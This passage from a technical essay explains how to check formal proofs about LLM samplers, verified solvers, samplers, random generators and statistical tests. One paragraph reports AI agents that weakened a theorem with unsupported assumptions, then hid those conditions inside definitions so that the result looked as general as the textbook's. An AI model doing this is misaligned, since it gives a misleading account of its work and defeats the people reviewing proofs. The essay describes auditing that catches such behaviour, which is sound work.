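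If *u* is exactly 1, which can happen when a program rounds a 64-bit number to 32 bits, *g* is +∞. A masked token's score is then −∞ + ∞, which floating-point arithmetic records as "not a number". Some routines for finding a maximum return the position of such a value. Redrawing any *u* that equals 0 or 1 prevents both problems.

Software errors can make very unlikely tokens common without making any forbidden token possible. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled in some cases. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Any proved bound on the probability of such characters would have assumed that the sampler could return the most likely token.

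### Logits that depend on other requests

Even with a perfect sampler, the probabilities may differ between runs. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the numbers, because each intermediate sum is rounded. An engine's order of addition often depends on how many requests it processes together, which varies with how busy the server is. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests.

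Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model. The runs used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random, but still produced 80 different outputs. Inference engines can largely avoid this variation on fixed hardware by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

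Chordiya measured the effect on a laptop with a model whose weights were rounded to a few bits. Processing the last five tokens together instead of one at a time changed the logits by up to about 0.1. If no logit changes by more than 0.1, then at temperature 1 each token's probability changes by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22, and the total variation distance is at most 0.05. This affects the three kinds of claims differently:

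- A masked token keeps probability zero, because its logit is −∞ whatever the others are. Top-*k* and top-*p* limits are less reliable, since a small change can move a token across the cut-off.
- If a bad token has probability at most 10⁻⁶ after every possible text, the bound rises to 1.22 × 10⁻⁶. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that it ever appears is then at most 0.00122 instead of 0.001.
- A proof that two decoders have the same output distribution no longer applies exactly. The general bound for repeated draws reaches 1 after about 20 tokens and guarantees nothing beyond that, though the real difference may be much smaller.

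Speculative decoding is exposed to this problem because it checks several tokens at once, while ordinary decoding processes them one at a time. The theorem guarantees that the output follows the target distribution calculated during the check, which may differ slightly from the one ordinary decoding would have used. Chordiya therefore compared greedy outputs with and without drafting on an ordinary processor with 32-bit arithmetic, where batch size made no difference. The outputs were identical for all five prompts tested.

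### What Lean has checked

The closest machine-checked result concerns forbidden tokens. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (November 2026) describes about 9,400 lines of Lean on masks that force a model's output to follow a grammar, such as the format of a data file. Under stated assumptions, the masks are *sound* (they permit only tokens that fit the grammar) and *complete* (they permit all such tokens). The difficulty is that tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar, since one token can contain the end of a number and the comma after it. To conclude that a forbidden token never appears, a reader must also assume that the engine gives the mask the right text and that the sampler never returns a masked token. The failures that Ding and colleagues found violate the first of these two assumptions.

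*Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) also comes with a Lean package, but its theorems are about speed and the best number of tokens to draft. Neither the theorem that speculative sampling preserves the distribution nor the Gumbel-max trick appears to have a machine-checked proof.

The speculative sampling theorem should be easy to formalize for a single token, because it involves only finite sums. The written proof can skip the case where *p* and *q* are equal. The residual is then zero everywhere and can't be scaled to add up to 1. The program never uses the residual in this case, because it accepts every draft, but a Lean user would still have to define the replacement step for it. Chordiya's program handles this case by drawing from *p*.

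A theorem about a whole engine would need many more hypotheses. Ding and colleagues prove on paper that prompt lookup leaves the distribution of returned outputs unchanged if the following conditions hold:

- The engine accepts drafts using the distribution that they really came from, and carries out the acceptance and replacement steps correctly.
- The random numbers for each position are independent of everything the engine decided earlier.
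- The draft depends only on the text that the engine has already accepted.
- At every position, the processors see exactly the text before that position, and their notes are equivalent to those they would have kept without drafting.
- Before each new token, the engine applies its stopping rule to the accepted text, and it discards anything beyond the stopping point.
- The engine returns the accepted text as ordinary decoding would.

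A formal version would also have to specify how the logits are produced. It could assume that they don't depend on the batch, but then the theorem would not apply to the laptop setup that Chordiya measured. Or it could include a bound on how much they change with the batch and prove a correspondingly weaker conclusion.

The Gumbel-max trick has a finite outcome, but its proof uses continuous random numbers and the fact that ties have probability zero, so it requires measures or a logic such as Continuous Total Eris. A user who wants to stay with finite tables could instead verify a table-lookup sampler like the one Voráček and Hein use for image noise. That proof would describe the program's own grid, including its rounding of small probabilities, but would apply only to an engine that samples this way.

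## Checking the path from the proof to the running program

Suppose a supplier has a machine-checked proof that a sampler fails with probability at most 0.001. A buyer can check this claim in five steps: read the formal statement, check the numerical calculations, check the sampler's code, find out where its random bits come from, and test the running program. The statement comes first because it determines what the later steps must establish.

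### Read the statement

The reader should look for the type of distribution, the hypotheses and the axioms. The choice between finite tables, countable tables and measures, described earlier, limits what the theorem can cover. Lean lists the axioms on request, as in this invented example:

```
theorem sampler_ok (bits : Source) (h : FairAndIndependent bits) :
    failureProbability bits ≤ 0.001 := ...

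#print axioms sampler_ok
-- 'sampler_ok' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are the three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` makes equivalent elements equal when a user groups them into classes. An unfinished step would add `sorryAx` to the list. The list omits the hypothesis `h`, that the bits are fair and independent, because it is part of the theorem's statement. If the deployed program uses biased bits, the theorem is still true and Lean still prints the same three axioms, but the bound of 0.001 doesn't apply to the program.

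A proof can take results from other papers as axioms or as hypotheses. Continuous-Eris assumes two facts about integrals as axioms, so Rocq's version of this command lists them. Li and colleagues' work on learning with several labels takes results from earlier papers as hypotheses, so the axiom check lists only the three standard axioms. They explain this in their appendix, where they also say that their extension to learners that return several labels at once has no formal proof.

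Those hypotheses were deliberate, unlike the ones AI agents may add to get past a step they can't prove. Wei and colleagues give an example from a theorem about the smallest risk any statistical estimator can achieve. The textbook theorem covers "bowl-shaped" losses, which, roughly, never fall as the estimate moves away from the truth. The agents added four assumptions, including that the loss grows without limit. That assumption excludes a bowl-shaped loss that is often useful, a loss of 1 whenever the error exceeds some tolerance. Comparing the agents' theorem with the textbook's exposed all four assumptions, and the agents then found a proof that didn't need them.

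In a second case, the agents moved two unsupported conditions out of the theorem and into the definitions it used, which made the theorem look as general as the textbook's when it wasn't. A reader therefore has to check definitions too, though there are far fewer of them than proofs. The library of Wei and colleagues has about 80,700 lines but only about 240 definitions, and a single theorem depends on only some of them. Their audit tool also stores a copy of each main statement and the definitions behind it, and flags any later change.

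The last check is whether all of a theorem's hypotheses can hold at once. Suppose a theorem assumes that a sampler stops within ten fair coin flips and returns each of three results with probability exactly 1/3. No such sampler exists, because ten flips can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/1,024, and 1/3 is not one of them. Since the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, including a failure probability of zero.

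Differences between a formal statement and the published text can also be harmless, if someone lists them. In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) proves that accurate learners of a certain kind must reveal, through their losses, which examples they trained on. An appendix matches each result to its Lean version, though Yueksel acknowledges that the match between text and code "rests on reading them side by side". In one case the Lean theorem has a smaller constant than the text, and the experiments and several short steps have no formal version. The Lean definition of information also returns 0 when the true value is infinite, the same problem as with expected values, so Yueksel proved that the infinite case never arises in these theorems.

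Lean reports no error when a theorem has a bad hypothesis. The problem appears when someone tries to apply the theorem to the deployed system and can't prove that hypothesis. A buyer can therefore ask the supplier to apply the theorem to one concrete case in Lean, with every hypothesis proved. The smallest case of Li and colleagues' lower bound, mentioned earlier, is an example. Some hypotheses about the physical machine, such as that its random bits are fair, can't be proved in Lean, so the supplier has to list them separately.

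### Check the numbers

A correct theorem may still depend on a number computed by an unverified program. The controller guarantees described earlier, for instance, come from solvers that calculate the probability of reaching a goal in a Markov decision process. A common method for this calculation can stop at a badly wrong answer.

This method, *value iteration*, starts by giving goal states the value 1 and all other states the value 0. In each round, it replaces the value of each non-goal state with the expected value after one step, using the best action. The values rise towards the true probabilities, and the program usually stops when a round changes them by less than some threshold.

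Suppose a machine reaches its goal with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷ per step, breaks down with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays as it is. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.8. The first round of value iteration raises the machine's value from 0 to 4 × 10⁻⁷. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program stops there because the change is too small, and it reports 4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.8. A smaller threshold would fix this case but fail for a slower machine.

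*Interval iteration* also runs the calculation from above, starting with the value 1 for every state except failure. After one round, the machine's upper value is 0.9999999. The lower value is still near 0, so the program continues. The gap is multiplied by 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷ each round and takes about 28 million rounds to fall below one millionth. If the program stopped after 10 million rounds, it would still return correct bounds, about 0.7946 and 0.8014.

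But the upper values can get stuck. Suppose a controller can either wait, which changes nothing, or act, which reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails. The best possible probability is 1/2, but the upper value starts at 1 and stays there, because in every round the solver takes the larger of 1 (for waiting) and 1/2 (for acting). The solver therefore has to simplify the model first. To calculate the highest probability, it merges each group of states in which a controller could remain forever into one state, removes the option to wait there, and counts groups with no exit as failures. To calculate the lowest, it counts every such group outside the goal as a failure, because the worst controller would stay there.

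Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, proved in Isabelle that this simplification preserves the true probabilities and that the two bounds then converge. They had reason to want a machine-checked proof, because the published pseudocode for another method, meant to repair value iteration, had an omission that affected only 1 of 78 models in a standard benchmark set. A hand-written implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards also failed to converge on some inputs.

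Their proof of convergence assumes exact real numbers. To get a fast program, they used *directed rounding*, in which the processor rounds results in a chosen direction instead of to the nearest floating-point number. The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With two significant decimal digits, it would store 1/3 as 0.33 for the lower bound and 0.34 for the upper. Squaring these and rounding the same way gives 0.10 and 0.12. The true value, 1/9, lies between them, and nobody has to calculate how large the rounding errors are.

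The proof relates floating-point numbers to the real numbers they bound. A floating-point number *f* represents a real number *r* as a lower bound if 0 ≤ *f* ≤ *r*. Kohlen and colleagues proved that each operation the program uses preserves this relation and the corresponding one for upper bounds. The numbers must be non-negative because −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1.

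Comparisons need more care, because knowing that one number is at least 3 and another is at least 4 doesn't show which is larger. Rounding can therefore change the result when the program tests whether the gap is small enough to stop. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the bounds are correct after any number of iterations, so they hold even if the program stops early or late.

They then replaced the abstract algorithm in stages, first with a version that uses efficient data structures and finally with a program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers for C and Rust also produce. Isabelle checked each replacement. The final theorem is that if the LLVM program receives a well-formed, simplified model, the true probability for every state lies between the two numbers the program returns.

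That theorem does not require the two numbers to be close together, so a program that always returned 0 and 1 would satisfy it. This kind of numerical failure is easy to spot because the user sees a wide interval. The verified program narrowed the gap to one in a million on all 49 benchmark problems, which had between 1 million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as two unverified implementations, and no run reached the ten-minute time limit. It used about 20% more memory than one implementation and the same amount as the other.

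Kohlen and colleagues built the program into an existing tool, mcsta, and several parts around it remain unverified. The tool's own code reads and simplifies the model. If that code leaves a group of states unmerged, the upper values can get stuck, and if it merges the wrong states, the bounds may be wrong. Other unverified code converts each probability from a fraction to two floating-point numbers. It first converts the numerator and denominator, then divides them twice, rounding down once and up once. A 64-bit floating-point number cannot exactly represent every whole number above 2⁵³, so converting a very large numerator or denominator could introduce an error before the division.

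Another approach is to let an unverified solver find the bounds and have a small verified program check them. Kohlen and colleagues suggest running one more round and confirming that no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises. This would show that some solution of the equations lies between the bounds. Showing that this solution is the true probability would also require proof that the model has been simplified correctly.

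### Check the sampler

The code must still draw from the distribution in the theorem. One option, which SampCert also uses, is to generate the running code from a verified sampler.

*Formally Verified Samplers From Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Bagnall, 2023) applies this to a whole language. Bagnall's compiler, Zar, turns a short program with random choices, loops and conditions into a sampler whose only source of randomness is fair coin flips. One example program flips a biased coin until the first tail, counts the heads, and keeps the result only if the count is prime.

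Zar first translates the program into a tree of random choices, then replaces each biased choice with fair flips. For a choice that should be "true" with probability 2/3, two flips give four equally likely results. The sampler can return "true" for two of them, return "false" for one, and start again on the fourth. This takes 2.67 flips on average. If the two results that return "true" both begin with heads, the sampler can skip the second flip after a head, which reduces the average to 2. Zar makes such simplifications automatically.

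Rocq has checked the translation. The main theorem is that if the input bits are uniformly distributed, the share of samples with any given property converges, as more samples are drawn, to the probability defined by the source program. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the source program itself. The trusted base also includes the step that turns the Rocq sampler into OCaml or Python, and a short piece of OCaml code that supplies the bits.

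Conditions on rare events make these samplers slow, because a sampler starts over whenever its draw fails the condition. In the prime-number example, if the coin lands heads with probability 2/3, the count is prime about 32% of the time, so the sampler needs about three attempts per result. If the probability of heads is 1/5, the count is prime 3.9% of the time, and the sampler needs about 26 attempts.

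For a sampler that has to be fast, it may be better to verify a specific algorithm. Even simulating a die roll is easy to get wrong. A common shortcut takes a random byte, a number from 0 to 255, and returns the remainder after division by 6. The results 0 to 3 each come from 43 of the 256 bytes, but 4 and 5 each come from only 42. Bagnall notes that this type of bias has broken cryptographic guarantees.

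The *Fast Dice Roller*, an algorithm by Lumbroso, has no such bias. To draw a number from 0 to *n* − 1, it keeps a range size *v*, which starts at 1, and a number *c* that is always uniform between 0 and *v* − 1. Each round doubles *v* and uses a coin flip to replace *c* with 2*c* or 2*c* + 1. If *c* is at least *n*, the algorithm subtracts *n* from both *v* and *c*. It then returns *c* if *v* is at least *n*, and otherwise starts another round.

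To simulate a six-sided die, the program flips a coin three times to get a number from 0 to 7, and returns the number if it is 5 or less. If it is 6 or 7, the program subtracts 6, which leaves 0 or 1 with equal probability, and uses the result as the first flip of the next attempt. This reduces the average number of flips from 4 to 3.67.

*Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (Batz, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) proves that all the algorithm's results are equally likely by showing that every round preserves the uniform distribution of *c*. The proof covers every *n* at once, whereas automatic tools for finite models can check only one *n* at a time. It is a written proof, not a machine-checked one, and it leaves out termination, so its conclusion would also hold for a program that never returned anything.

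The missing step looks easy. The range *v* is at least 1 and doubles until it reaches *n* or more. Since *v* is then still below 2*n*, the probability that *c* is less than *n* and the program stops is above 1/2. If it doesn't stop, it tries again after a limited number of flips, so it terminates with probability 1.

Batz and colleagues also verify the *Fast Loaded Dice Roller*, which draws results with unequal whole-number weights. For weights 3, 2 and 1, it adds a fourth result with weight 2, to bring the total to 8, and starts again whenever it draws that result. The algorithm may use more flips than the minimum, but it avoids the enormous tables that some optimal samplers need. The proof shows that each result's probability is at most the intended value. If the program terminates with probability 1, the probabilities add up to 1, so each must equal its intended value. Batz and colleagues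 again leave the termination proof to future work.

These methods produce whole numbers or choices from a list. To approximate continuous distributions, Saad and Lee generate exact samplers from code for a *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), which gives the probability that the result is at most *x*. The code returns floating-point numbers, each of which is a whole number divided by a power of two. The probability of a single result is the difference between two neighbouring CDF values, so it has the same form. As explained earlier, a sampler can produce such probabilities exactly with a limited number of coin flips. Saad and Lee's generator uses the smallest possible number of flips on average.

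The sampler matches the CDF in the code, not the ideal CDF, so the modelling gap remains, but the user now has a specific function to check. If each coded value is within *e* of the ideal value, the probability of any interval is off by at most 2*e*. Ordinary libraries don't allow this check, because their samplers don't follow their own CDFs. In one typical implementation of the exponential distribution, the function that inverts the CDF returns 16.635 for the largest floating-point number below 1, but the correct inverse of the coded CDF at that point is 16.230.

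Saad and Lee's samplers used 2.6 to 142 times fewer random bits than those in the GNU Scientific Library, with competitive running times. Saad and Lee give written proofs of their theorems, and the C library that implements the method is part of the trusted base.

An incorrect sampler may run without any errors. Often the sign of failure is that the program calls a sampler with no proof, such as a faster library routine, instead of the one the supplier proved a theorem about. The buyer should therefore trace which function the program calls.

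### Check the bits

All these proofs assume fair, independent coin flips, but deployed programs use a pseudorandom generator. A generator with a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different streams. There are 2¹²⁸ possible sequences of 128 flips, so fair coins produce one of the generator's sequences with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The total variation distance, the usual measure of the difference between two such sources, is therefore almost 1, and the earlier rule for adding an error *h* to a probability gives no useful bound.

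A cryptographic generator is designed so that nobody who lacks the seed can feasibly distinguish its output from fair flips. If it meets this goal, a failure bound proved for fair flips also holds for the generator's output, apart from a negligible error, as long as a program can recognize a failure and the seed is secret and unpredictable. If a sampler failed with probability 0.001 on fair flips but 0.01 on the generator's output, anyone could distinguish the two by running the sampler and counting failures. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this goal, so the assumption that it does belongs in the trusted base.

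Common scientific libraries don't use cryptographic random-number generators by default. NumPy uses PCG64, and on GPUs PyTorch uses Philox, whose designers weakened a cipher to make it faster. This is usually fine for ordinary simulations. The risk is greater when someone might gain from predicting or influencing the output, as with privacy noise or robustness certificates.

An attacker may also tamper with the generator itself. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that, in randomized smoothing, a small change to the generator could overstate or understate a classifier's robustness by a factor of up to 81. As in the false certificates described earlier, the votes come from the wrong noise distribution. The altered generator passed the randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. Dahiya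 and colleagues expect that similar attacks could work against differential privacy.

A cryptographic generator helps protect against outsiders who try to predict the bits. Such generators also typically mix in randomness from hardware, so both parts would have to fail before the output became easy to predict. Neither part protects against someone who can replace the generator's code. A buyer can check for that by recording the seed and any hardware input, generating the same stream with an independent implementation, and comparing the two streams bit by bit. If they differ, one of the implementations is wrong.

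A program can also break the independence assumption by misusing a sound random number generator. If two worker processes start from the same seed, they add identical noise to their results, and anyone can remove the noise by subtracting one result from the other. This failure shows up as repeated values in the output.

### Test the deployed sampler

Tests can find mistakes in all the unverified parts at once, but they have limits that are easy to calculate. If a tester makes *n* independent draws and counts how often an event occurs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, the observed share is within

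√(ln 40 / (2*n*))

of the true probability. For 200,000 draws, the number that Ding and colleagues used for each configuration in their tests of speculative decoding, this is 0.003. To divide the error by 10, the tester needs 100 times as many draws.

If a rare event has probability *p*, a tester misses it in all *n* draws with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than one in a billion, a tester needs about 3 billion draws without seeing it. That takes 50 minutes at a million draws per second, or 95 years on one machine if each draw is a language model response that takes one second. If the event occurs once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 billion draws.

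| Claim to establish with 95% confidence | Draws |
|---|---|
| One event's probability, to within 0.003 | 200,000 |
| One event's probability, to within 0.0001 | 184 million |
| An event is rarer than one in a million | 3 million, with none observed |
| An event is rarer than one in a billion | 3 billion, with none observed |
| The total variation distance, to within 0.01, for 50,257 possible tokens | 170 million |

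The last row is much more demanding than the first because total variation distance covers every possible event. The number comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 2⁵⁰²⁵⁷ sets of tokens at once.

Whether a test finds an error can depend on which event it checks. In the byte-based die roll described earlier, each result from 0 to 3 is too likely by only 0.0013, so a test that checks one result at a time over 200,000 draws would probably miss the bias. The event "3 or less" is too likely by 0.0052, and a test of that event with the same number of draws would probably find the bias. If the program used a 32-bit number instead of a byte, that difference would fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and finding it would take about 10¹⁹ draws. Bagnall warns that tests are unlikely to detect small biases and rare errors of this kind.

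A tester who looks at the data before choosing an event can always find something unusual, so the tester should fix the events and the decision rule in advance. Checking many events at once adds little to the margin of error. With 200,000 draws, the margin rises from 0.003 for one event to 0.005 for 1,000.

No number of tests can prove a claim that something never happens, though a single observation can refute it. The same is true of pure differential privacy, which a single extremely rare result can break. Tests also cover only the settings the tester used, and a different batch size, processor or library version may change the distribution.

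A tester can check some samplers without statistics, because the code is a deterministic function of its random bits. The die roll above uses one byte, so running it on all 256 possible bytes gives its exact output probabilities and reveals the bias. A sampler that uses 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a fast program can go through in hours. For a sampler that uses more bits, the tester can feed the same recorded bits to the deployed code and to a verified version, if both use bits in the same order. Any difference between their outputs is an error, however rarely it would occur in normal use.
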